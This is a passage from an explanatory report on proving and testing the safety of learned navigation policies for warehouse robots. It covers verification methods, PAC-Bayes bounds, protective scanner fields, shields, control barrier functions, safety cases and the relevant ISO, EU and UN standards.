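The checks also cover only one decision at a time. The TurtleBot in this study moves in separate steps, so refusing to move forward is enough to avoid a collision in the next step. The warehouse robot needs 1.1 metres to stop when travelling at 1.5 metres per second. Even if its developers proved that the policy always commands a stop when an obstacle is within half a metre, the robot could still hit it.

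To prove that a whole trip is safe, developers need to define a set of safe situations that includes every permitted start and excludes every collision. They then have to show that from every situation in the set, the policy's next command leads to another situation in the set, whatever nearby people and obstacles do, so the robot can never leave it. This requires a model of the robot's motion, sensors and surroundings as well as the network.

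Amir and colleagues could check several decisions in a row only when the robot turned on the spot. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighboring beams, so six of the seven distances just shift by one place. Driving forward changes all the distances in ways that depend on the layout. Longer sequences also take far more computing, since the solver must handle a copy of the network for each step. It usually finished one-step checks in seconds, but 12-step checks often took hours, and about 29% of them reached the 12-hour limit. The researchers leave deeper networks, and policies with memory among moving objects, to future work.

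Another approach, reachability analysis, calculates a set that contains every position the robot could reach over several steps. The study with 500 laboratory trials of a Jackal applied it to trained policies, but a few of those trials were still unsafe. A real robot can leave the calculated set if its motion or sensors differ from the model.

Such guarantees are especially vulnerable to persistent sensor errors. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) presents a certificate that lets a robot proceed once it has collected enough evidence that the way is clear. The certificate assumes that sensor errors are independent from one scan to the next. In 54 simulated scenarios with stronger but independent errors, the robot had no collisions, though it failed to finish 14 trips. When errors persisted at the same place, the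 certificate's stated guarantee no longer held. The robot finished none of the 54 trips, stopping in 52 and failing to find a path in the other two. A simpler method that took a fixed number of scans finished 30 trips under these conditions but collided in seven.

### A bound for new layouts from the same generator

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds do not require modeling every step. They limit how much worse a policy can do on new layouts than on its training layouts. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues adapted the theory to robot control.

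The method works with a probability distribution over policies instead of a single one. The developers choose a first distribution $P_0$, the prior, before they see the training layouts. Training on $N$ random layouts then produces a second distribution $Q$, the posterior. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a common form of the bound guarantees that

$$C_{\text{new}}(Q) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\right)}{2N}}.$$

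If the cost is 1 for an episode with a collision and 0 otherwise, $C_{\text{train}}$ is the collision rate on the training layouts and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected rate on new ones. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior, so the penalty is larger for a policy that has memorised its layouts.

Suppose the warehouse policies collide in 2% of 1,000 training layouts, the KL term is 10, and the developers want 95% confidence. The square-root term is then 9.3%, so the collision rate on new layouts is at most 11.3%. With 100,000 training layouts, the bound falls to 3.0%. A tighter form of the bound helps when collisions are rare. With no collisions in the 1,000 training layouts, it gives 1.7%. A separate test on 1,000 held-out layouts without a collision would give a bound of 0.3%.

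If a developer has a fast procedural generator, a held-out test is therefore simpler and usually gives a tighter bound. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when layouts are scarce, such as when each one is a scan of a real building, because it can use the same layouts for both training and the guarantee.

The bound assumes that the new layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts. A valid bound for Jestel and colleagues' sparse specialist, calculated from open floors, would not cover the mazes, where the policy nearly always collided. The bound also applies only to the average over policies drawn from the posterior, so developers who install a single policy on every robot need a further argument for that policy.

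### Bounding the error of a mathematical model

All proofs about motion depend on a model, so it would help to know how wrong the model can be. In March 2026, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, proposed a way to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. For a state $x$, a command $u$ and random noise $w$, the model predicts the next state $f(x,u)$ and the simulator produces $\hat f(x,u,w)$. The simulation-gap function $\gamma$ satisfies

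$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\hat f_i(x,u,w)\right] - f_i(x,u)\right| \;\le\; \gamma_i(x,u)$$

for each component $i$ of the state, such as the robot's position or heading. It therefore limits the average error of a single step.

To find $\gamma$, the researchers spread sample points over the possible states. At each point, they simulated one step of each command 1,000 times and compared the average result with the model. They fitted a formula that exceeds the measured differences, and added margins for random error and for the states between the sample points. The margins are valid only if the simulator's randomness has a known limit and its average response changes smoothly between states. The researchers estimated both properties from data.

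They used the result to design a conventional controller that tolerates any model error up to $\gamma$. They tested it on a TurtleBot in the Gazebo simulator, in a 4-by-4-metre area with fixed obstacles. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position, while an earlier controller, whose gap function ignored the simulator's randomness, had collisions in 44 of 1,000. In a second test, the new controller kept the average path of a simulated pendulum within its limits in PyBullet, another physics simulator, where the earlier controller had failed.

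The paper's 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot is the stated confidence that the average path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. It is not the share of trips without collisions, because an average path can pass 20 centimetres from a rack while individual runs stray 30 centimetres from that path and hit the rack. The settings printed in the paper give only about 57% when entered into its own formula, so the figure itself is also doubtful. The bound is loose as well, since it allows a position error of about 11 centimetres per step, although the robot moves at most 1 centimetre in that time.

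The method would be hard to apply directly to the warehouse robot's policy. Sample points can cover the TurtleBot's state, which is three numbers for its position on the floor and its heading, but not every combination of 1,200 lidar distances. Sangeerth and colleagues also assume that the simulator closely matches reality, and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. If Gazebo makes the brakes too strong, the real robot can still hit the rack even if the bound is correct for the simulator.

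## What changes when a separate safety system can stop the robot?

Most industrial mobile robots rely on a safety-rated scanner, rather than their navigation software, to keep people safe. The scanner triggers a protective stop when something comes too close, independently of the navigation policy. This can support much stronger claims about contact with people than tests of the policy can, but only in situations the scanner covers.

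### How long the protective field must be

The policy still sends speed and turning commands to the motors, while the scanner compares each scan with zones that an engineer has drawn around the robot. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), a guide from a scanner manufacturer, describes the two main kinds of zone. An object in the warning field slows the robot, and one in the smaller protective field stops it.

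The protective field has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. If $v$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ the total response time of the scanner and controller, and $a$ the braking deceleration, the minimum length is

$$L = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. At 1 metre per second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the field must be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres long.

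Engineers then add safety margins. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) requires 10 centimetres in every case and up to 15 more if the vehicle is low to the ground, because the scanner detects a person's leg and the foot sticks out in front of it. Reflectors close behind the field add another 20 centimetres, and worn brakes require a further margin. The table includes only the first two margins, 25 centimetres in total.

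| Speed | Minimum field | With margins | Minimum field if the person keeps walking towards the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.53 m | 1.56 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.05 m | 2.88 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.58 m | 1.83 m | 4.46 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.60 m | 2.85 m | 6.28 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second more than triples the field's minimum length, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A slower response also lengthens the field. By default, the scanner must detect an object in two successive scans, and engineers can require more so that dust doesn't stop the robot. If the extra scans take 0.1 seconds, the field grows by 20 centimetres at 2 metres per second.

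The last column assumes that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, whereas SICK's standard calculation assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still. The conditional guarantee in the opening table was that the robot would stop before anyone reached it, provided the scanner reports everyone within 5 metres. By the last column's figures, this guarantee can hold when the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second but not at 2.

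A field long enough for a robot moving at 2 metres per second would stop a slow robot nearly 3 metres from every packing station, so many robots switch to shorter fields as they slow down. A wrong speed reading could then select a field that is too short, so SICK calls for two independent wheel sensors.

The margins also apply on both sides, so a robot 0.7 metres wide has a protective field 1.2 metres wide. In an aisle 1.1 metres wide, the racks would trigger a stop. A policy trained without simulated protective fields may learn to use aisles that the real robot can't enter.

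### Shields

Software called a shield can also correct the policy's commands before they reach the motors. It replaces a command only if that command would lead to a violation of a stated rule, such as "never touch an obstacle". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains that a shield depends on the rule, a simplified model of the surroundings, and the inputs and outputs it monitors, but not on how the policy works internally. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that designers who build a rule into training must retrain the policy when the rule changes, whereas a shield can treat the existing policy as a black box.

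One way to build a shield is to work backwards from collisions. A program marks every collision in the model as unsafe. It then marks each situation in which every available command could lead to an unsafe situation, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The warehouse robot needs more than 1 metre to brake from 1.5 metres per second, so the program marks travelling at that speed with a pallet 1 metre ahead as unsafe. The shield therefore has to intervene earlier.

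The shield's guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the model caps people's walking speed at 1.6 metres per second, the guarantee doesn't cover someone running. A shield that gets its obstacle positions from the policy's own camera will also miss whatever the camera misses.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses safety as a number $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For the warehouse robot, $h$ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The barrier condition limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

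$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\,h.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the robot drives straight at a pallet, $h$ falls at the robot's speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when $h$ is 3 metres and up to 0.3 metres per second when $h$ is 0.6 metres, and the limit reaches zero at the boundary.

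At each step, a small optimisation program finds the permitted command $u$ closest to the policy's command:

$$u^\star = \arg\min_u \;\|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. The proof that the robot never leaves the safe region rests on several assumptions:

- The robot starts in the safe region, and the program has the correct positions and speeds of all obstacles.
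- The robot can carry out the correction. Following $v = \alpha h$ requires a deceleration of $\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 1$, this is 1.5 metres per second squared at 1.5 metres per second, more than the warehouse robot's brakes can deliver.
- Some command always satisfies the condition for every obstacle at once. If people approach from both sides, there may be none.
- The program updates often enough. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove for a simple motion model that $h$ can fall short of its limit by an amount that shrinks with the time step, and they suggest steps of 0.01 seconds or less. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the warehouse robot moves 15 centimetres between updates.

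Real robots can break these assumptions without anyone noticing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested learned barriers on a ground robot among static obstacles. The robot completed all ten trials with either of two barrier filters and seven with the best unfiltered planner, a difference that could be due to chance. During one filtered run, the barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, where the guarantee no longer applies. The robot didn't collide because the designers had added a physical margin around the obstacles.

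### One policy with and without a filter

In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a wheeled robot with one forward-facing camera. They built a barrier filter that used obstacle positions from photorealistic copies of three real places, then trained a network to imitate its corrections using three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's command. The table shows the results for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 100 simulated and 10 real trials per place and setting.

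| Place | Success, without → with filter | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, simulated | 56% → 87% | 44% → 10% | 0% → 3% |
| Lobby, simulated | 56% → 82% | 44% → 16% | 0% → 2% |
| Library, simulated | 37% → 65% | 63% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| Outdoors, real | 50% → 80% | 50% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Lobby, real | 20% → 60% | 80% → 20% | 0% → 20% |
| Library, real | 50% → 70% | 50% → 30% | 0% → 0% |

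Across the three real places, collisions fell from 18 to 7 in 30 trials, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop supports a comparison claim, but a robot that collides this often is nowhere near safe enough for a warehouse.

Imperfect imitation explains only part of the remaining risk. The original filter, which calculated the barrier condition directly, still had collisions in 5% to 12% of simulated trials with this policy. It accounted only for people who had recently been in the camera's view, and it relied on estimates of where they would go next. When the allowance for errors in those estimates was removed, its collisions with people rose from 7.3% to 12.1%, averaged over three policies and all three places. Yoo and colleagues describe the allowance as a margin, not a probabilistic guarantee.

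### From a claim about the policy to a claim about the safety system

With an independent scanner, the developers can claim that the robot will stop before it touches a stationary person who is in the scanner's plane when the field reaches them. The claim depends on the scanner, the controller, the brakes, the load and the speed limit, but not on the policy's weights. Retraining the policy therefore doesn't invalidate the evidence for this claim, although it resets the count of collision-free trips for claims about the policy itself.

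The safety system also makes very low failure rates easier to justify. The Robot Report gives a dangerous failure rate below 0.00000015 per hour for ADAR One, a certified ultrasonic sensor from Sonair. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 20 million failure-free hours, or about 2,300 years with one sensor. Certification relies instead on analyzing the sensor's design and its ability to detect its own faults. The rate covers only failures of the sensor, not worn brakes or people outside its range.

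### What the protective field doesn't cover

A flat scanning plane misses anything above or below it, such as the table tops and empty pallets described earlier, and can also miss parts of people. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, gives the example of a worker crouching beside a moving robot, with head and torso low in its path but outside the plane. Sandven sells a product that addresses this problem, but his description of the geometry is correct.

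People can also enter the field close to the robot. If someone steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres before it starts to brake, and hits the person at almost full speed. To stop in time, it would have to approach the corner at no more than about 0.74 metres per second. The policy or a site speed limit has to keep the robot to that lower speed.

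Someone can still walk into the robot after it has stopped, and may trip over it or hit a sharp edge.

An overhanging load leaves the robot less room to stop. If boxes stick out 40 centimetres in front of the warehouse robot, a person at the edge of its 1.83-metre field is only 1.43 metres from the boxes. The robot needs 1.58 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so the boxes would hit the person at about 0.5 metres per second.

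Stopping can create hazards. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would shorten the braking distance from 1.1 to 0.3 metres, but it could tip over an unsecured stack of boxes 1 metre high and 40 centimetres deep. A stopped robot can also block a fire exit. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams need to define approved exit states for robots that lose their authorisation to operate. For the warehouse robot, one such state might be parked at the side of the aisle, if it can get there safely.

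Some hazards don't involve a collision with a person. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident in New Jersey in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital.

### Should the policy train with the safety system switched on?

If a filter corrects every dangerous command during training, the policy may never learn to avoid danger itself. Yang and colleagues tested this with a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Some policies trained with a barrier filter, some with a penalty for commands that would violate the barrier condition, and some with both. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random test layouts.

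| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to rely on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Adding the penalty largely solved the problem, because dangerous commands then lowered the reward even when the filter corrected them.

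When the filter is off at test time, most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty, since the policies trained with and without the filter differ by less than a percentage point. The difference grew to 4.1 points when the researchers added random errors to the robot's motion, with 91.7% for training with both the filter and the penalty and 87.6% for training with the penalty alone.

The developers of the warehouse robot should probably simulate the protective stops in training, since the real robot will have them, and penalise the policy for each one. They then need to run simulated tests both with the stops switched on, to support claims about the whole robot, and with them switched off, to show how much the policy relies on the scanner.

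### Protective stops are evidence about the policy

The policy still affects the risk to people, because no safety system works every time. Suppose the scanner and brakes fail to prevent contact once in every 10,000 times the policy drives at someone. If the policy does this once in 1,000 trips, contact occurs on 1 trip in 10 million. If it does this once in 10 trips, contact occurs on 1 trip in 100,000, which is ten times the limit in the example claim about real-world rates.

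Counting protective stops can distinguish these two policies even when both have zero collisions. Abi Hana and colleagues report that the three learned policies in the Idealworks trials averaged 5.7, 1.5 and 0.7 stops per trial over four scenarios.

The robot may have been stopped because someone stepped in front of it, which isn't the policy's fault, or when the policy was about to turn away and would have avoided a collision anyway. Developers should therefore log the robot's speed, the object's position and whether the object was moving. They can then recreate the stops in simulation with the scanner switched off to estimate how many would have ended in a collision.

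### Should AI carry any safety function?

EHS Today argues that AI may choose routes and steer around congestion but should never decide whether a robot stops before reaching a worker. Nobody can fully predict how a learned system will behave in unusual situations, and it may fail without a safe fallback. A protective field follows a simple rule that engineers can check, and it works even when the navigation software is wrong about the scene. In the Machine Design interview, Sandven likewise recommends keeping the certified safety channel independent of AI perception.

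Geometric sensing alone misses some hazards. Abi Hana and colleagues point out that conventional navigation software treats an obstacle as an occupied cell, with no information about what it is or how it will move. The same applies to a scanner's protective field, which can't distinguish a person from a post or warn that someone is about to step out from behind a rack. A 3D sensor would detect a crouching worker but wouldn't recognise a leaking can. A camera with a learned detector might recognise both.

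The evidence favours keeping AI out of the final decision to stop. The learned filter that Yoo and colleagues tested prevented many collisions, but it failed far too often to be the final safeguard. AI can still add protection if it is only allowed to make the robot more cautious. For example, a learned detector could be allowed to slow the robot when someone is standing near a blind corner, but not to shorten the protective field or cancel a stop. If the detector misses the person, the scanner still works as before. But if the warehouse operator raises the speed limit at corners because the detector is there, people's safety depends on the detector, and the AI is then performing a safety function.

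## How do standards and safety cases treat simulation evidence?

Before a warehouse operator lets the robot drive among its staff, the developers usually have to convince someone outside their team, such as a customer, an independent assessor or an authority, that it is safe. Many use a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what is safe and under which conditions. The evidence includes test results, measurements and certificates, and the argument explains why they are enough to support the claim. Safety engineers call a fact that would invalidate the argument a defeater.

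### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The top-level claim could be the example from the start: in this warehouse, on day shifts and at up to 1.5 metres per second, the whole robot touches a person on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 trips. A short safety case might divide this claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the policy has practised in the conditions found at the site | Generator settings, compared with a survey of the warehouse | Simulated people always step aside |
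| Simulator validity: simulated driving matches real driving closely enough for this use | The same trips driven in the simulator and in the warehouse | All the comparisons took place on dry floors |
| Test coverage: the held-out tests include every kind of trip in realistic proportions | Test routes weighted by the site's trip records | The records come from a quiet month |
| Hardware trials: the real policy seldom drives at people | 3,000 real trips, with a log of every protective stop | The developers have retrained the policy since the trials |
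| Safety system: the robot stops in time when the policy does drive at someone | Scanner certificate, braking tests and field calculations | A load sticks out beyond the front of the robot |

Readers can easily misjudge the test coverage of a simulation study. Before their real trials, Abi Hana and colleagues ran 640 episodes with the iw.hub in the digital twin, and the better policy succeeded in 82% of them. All 640 used one arrangement of 22 objects, including pallets, dollies and forklifts, with enough space between the groups for the robot to pass. The episodes varied the start and goal, so they are good evidence about that arrangement but weak evidence about a warehouse where the pallets move every hour or block an aisle.

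The argument itself can also fail, even if all the evidence is sound. Suppose the hardware trials show that the policy drives at someone on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips, and 3,000 staged stops with a dummy show that the safety system fails fewer than 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000,000. (With 95% confidence in each number, the confidence in both together may be only 90%.)

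The multiplication is valid only if the safety system works as well in real emergencies as it did in the staged stops. The policy may drive at someone because that person has just stepped out from behind a rack, which is also when the scanner has the least time to react. If the robot can't stop in time in a tenth of these cases, contact occurs on up to 1 trip in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed limit.

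### AMLAS and the simulator as a source of data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, combines templates for safety arguments with a process for producing the evidence during development. This is because a safety case assembled after development may reveal missing evidence too late to collect it easily. The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and if a stage fails, developers may have to return to an earlier one.

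AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because the policy's actions determine what it experiences. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They treat the simulator as a source of data and apply the four properties that AMLAS requires of a dataset. The last column below applies these properties to the warehouse robot.

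| Property | What it means for a simulator | How the warehouse simulator could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It reproduces the real robot's dynamics | It brakes equally hard on wet and dry floors |
| Completeness | It covers the whole operating environment | It contains no glass doors and no empty pallets |
| Relevance | Its sensor inputs match those of the deployed robot | It supplies the exact direction to the goal |
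| Balance | Training explores widely and returns to situations where necessary | A blocked aisle appears once in 100,000 episodes |

AMLAS-RL also replaces the usual training and test datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they build the policy. This prevents one kind of leakage, in which developers tune the policy to the verification tests.

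Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding one obstacle and several risky zones. Their requirements were modest. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones and collide on no more than 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

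| | Requirement | Developers' own tests | Random verification trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in risky zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the developers' tests, but an independent team found in targeted trials that it failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the data-management stage and revising the plans. Without those trials, the policy would have gone on to deployment.

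The example's statistical evidence is less convincing. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 57.6% at 95% confidence, so the developers had not shown that it was at least 60%. The 19 collisions in the 250 trials near the obstacle are consistent with a true collision rate of about 11%, which is over the limit. The vehicle is also required never to spend more than 20 steps in risky zones, but the test results give only the average, 15.9 steps, and many missions could have exceeded 20.

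The verification team also used model checking, a formal method that calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. They built the model from 5,000 further trials, and it gave a success rate of 60.4% and a collision rate of 5.8%. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The results are plausible, which suggests a misprint, but an assessor would have to check which version the team ran.

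The largest gap is between the simulator and a real robot. Imrie and colleagues assume that Safety-Gymnasium captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so their example doesn't test the accuracy property. The relevance property would probably also fail on a physical vehicle, because the simulated vehicle has separate range sensors for goals, risky zones and obstacles. The team plans a demonstration with a physical robot, such as a Husky, after training in the Gazebo simulator. Until then, AMLAS-RL is a useful list of questions about a simulator, but it sets no threshold for how accurate the simulator must be.

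### What applies to mobile robots in December 2026

The main safety standard for the warehouse robot is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The final draft of the 2023 edition (ISO, 2023) lists tests of person detection, stability, structural strength and driving, and includes a mandatory annex on how to verify each requirement. Simulation does not appear in any of the headings. Developers can still use a simulator to find hazards and choose field sizes, but they should expect to show on a physical truck that it detects people and stops.

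The standard also covers the operating zone. According to its scope statement (ISO, 2023), the zone's condition significantly affects safety, and an annex specifies how to prepare the zone. A simulation report that omits aisle widths and floor conditions would therefore be little help to whoever prepares the warehouse.

ISO (2026) released a draft of the next edition for public comment until 9 September, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, listed the European version in August. The draft can still change, so the 2023 edition remains the one to follow.

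ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as one that delivers meals in a hotel. Its scope excludes industrial and medical applications, so it would not normally apply to the warehouse robot. The replacement for the 2014 first edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, so makers of service robots should check whether it has since come into effect.

An earlier draft of the new edition (ISO, 2024) has separate clauses on autonomous decisions and on localisation and navigation, each with subclauses on safe design, protective measures, information for users, and verification and validation. These headings don't establish whether simulated results can count towards validation or what criteria a trustworthy simulator must meet.

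Makers must also comply with European Union machinery law. Under the text as corrected in 2023, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so the directive still governs robots sold in December 2026. A maker planning a launch in early 2027 should check the consolidated text for later changes. The 2023 final draft of ISO 3691-4 lists its links to the old directive, so a maker can't assume that meeting that edition satisfies the new regulation.

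The regulation requires makers to involve an independent conformity-assessment body when they certify safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The risk assessment has to cover how the behaviour is intended to evolve after the sale, and the machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.

The warehouse robot's navigation policy would probably not trigger the independent assessment, because its weights don't change after delivery and a conventional scanner performs the safety function. A learned person detector that allows the robot to drive faster round blind corners is a less clear case. It performs a safety function, but lawyers could disagree about whether a network with fixed weights is "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or it might cover any learned behaviour.

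The regulation allows simulation results but gives them no special weight. The manufacturer's technical file must include the calculations and tests that show conformity. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, the development, testing and validation processes. A simulation report can go into this file, but the regulation doesn't specify how an assessor should judge the simulator behind it.

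### A standard for judging simulators

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026 on 7 October 2026. It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, meaning the simulator and everything connected to it for a test. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international consensus than a full ISO standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification, covering the environment's performance, how it was developed, and how it is used.

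The specification applies to open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the driving software receives prepared inputs, and its commands don't affect later ones. In a closed-loop test, each command changes the next observation, as in all the navigation episodes described so far. At the draft stage, ISO also mentioned tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to the simulation. Running the warehouse robot's policy on its onboard computer would replace a guessed computing delay with the real one.

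ISO (2026) does not cover validating individual simulation models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, or evaluating the driving system's performance. A qualified simulator could therefore still need separate evidence for its lidar and braking models, and qualifying it would not show that a policy tested in it is safe.

### The link to the UN driving rules

The specification supports two sets of United Nations rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which went to the UN's vehicle-standards forum in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

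Both also rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, contrasts this approach with a single pass-or-fail performance figure. For example, a manufacturer that reports a million simulated kilometres without a crash must also argue why those kilometres are relevant.

Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles in the countries that apply it, whereas the global regulation takes effect through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, explains that each participating country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the global regulation into its own rules.

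Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, within about a month.

ISO/PAS 34506 can supply evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185, but Highways News notes that it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Authorities may run their own virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the draft rules, says these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools used.

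### What a robot maker could borrow

Highways News reports that the specification is designed to work across transport sectors and names shipping and aviation. It doesn't name warehouse robots, but a maker could apply the same three levels:

- For performance, the developers compare simulated and real stopping distances, lidar scans and complete trips, and publish the errors.
- For the development process, they record each simulator version and repeat the affected comparisons after a change.
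- For usage, they state which claims the simulator may support, such as collision rates among static obstacles on dry floors at up to 1.5 metres per second.

The last item would be the most useful addition to many of the navigation studies described so far, because it would stop developers from treating a simulator that reliably ranks policies as if it also predicted the real-world collision rate. Developers who train and measure in different simulators would need to qualify the one in which they measure the collision rate.

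A maker could also combine virtual, track and real-world tests with monitoring after deployment, as the UN rules do. For the warehouse robot, an empty hall with movable racks could serve as the track. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* puts explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, including the parts on simulation credibility, which makes that text easier to adapt.

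Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and certain light road vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so its legal status doesn't carry over to warehouse robots. Qualifying a warehouse simulator under the ISO specification would not give the robot road-vehicle approval or replace the tests in ISO 3691-4.

Much of the technical content would also need replacing. Road scenarios involve lanes, traffic signs and other vehicles, while the warehouse robot needs scenarios with empty pallets, overhanging loads and people crouching beside racks. The comparison with a competent human driver is hard to transfer too, because nobody sits in a low delivery robot and drives it. A warehouse operator might compare the robot with a person driving a forklift, but a forklift is heavier and does different work.

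### Good records and a poor simulator

One objection to process-based rules is that a team may document everything correctly and still use an unrepresentative simulator. Suppose the developers log every version, review every change, and find that the simulator closely matches the real robot in tests among tall cardboard boxes on dry concrete, but the real warehouse has a wet loading bay and empty pallets. An assessor who checks only whether the records are complete will find nothing wrong. Similarly, anyone could reproduce the public settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, but those settings let simulated robots slide along walls, and success in simulation was a poor guide to real success.

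ISO/PAS 34506 excludes individual models, which strengthens the objection. In this example, the errors would be in the braking model and the choice of obstacles. A team could qualify the overall environment and treat its sensor and braking models as somebody else's responsibility.

Defenders of the approach can reply that records are only one of the three levels. An assessor who also examines performance and usage should notice that comparisons on dry concrete can't support a claim about a wet loading bay. Good records are still necessary because a March comparison may not apply to the simulator after an April update. Track and real-world tests can then expose errors that the simulator's developers never considered.

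This reply is convincing for dangers somebody has listed. If nobody thinks of glass doors, they can be missing from the simulator, the comparisons and the statement of permitted use. The developers can reduce this risk by choosing real trips at random from the site's records and writing down what the simulator predicts for each before driving them. They could also borrow a rule from AMLAS-RL and let people who did not build the simulator choose the difficult cases.
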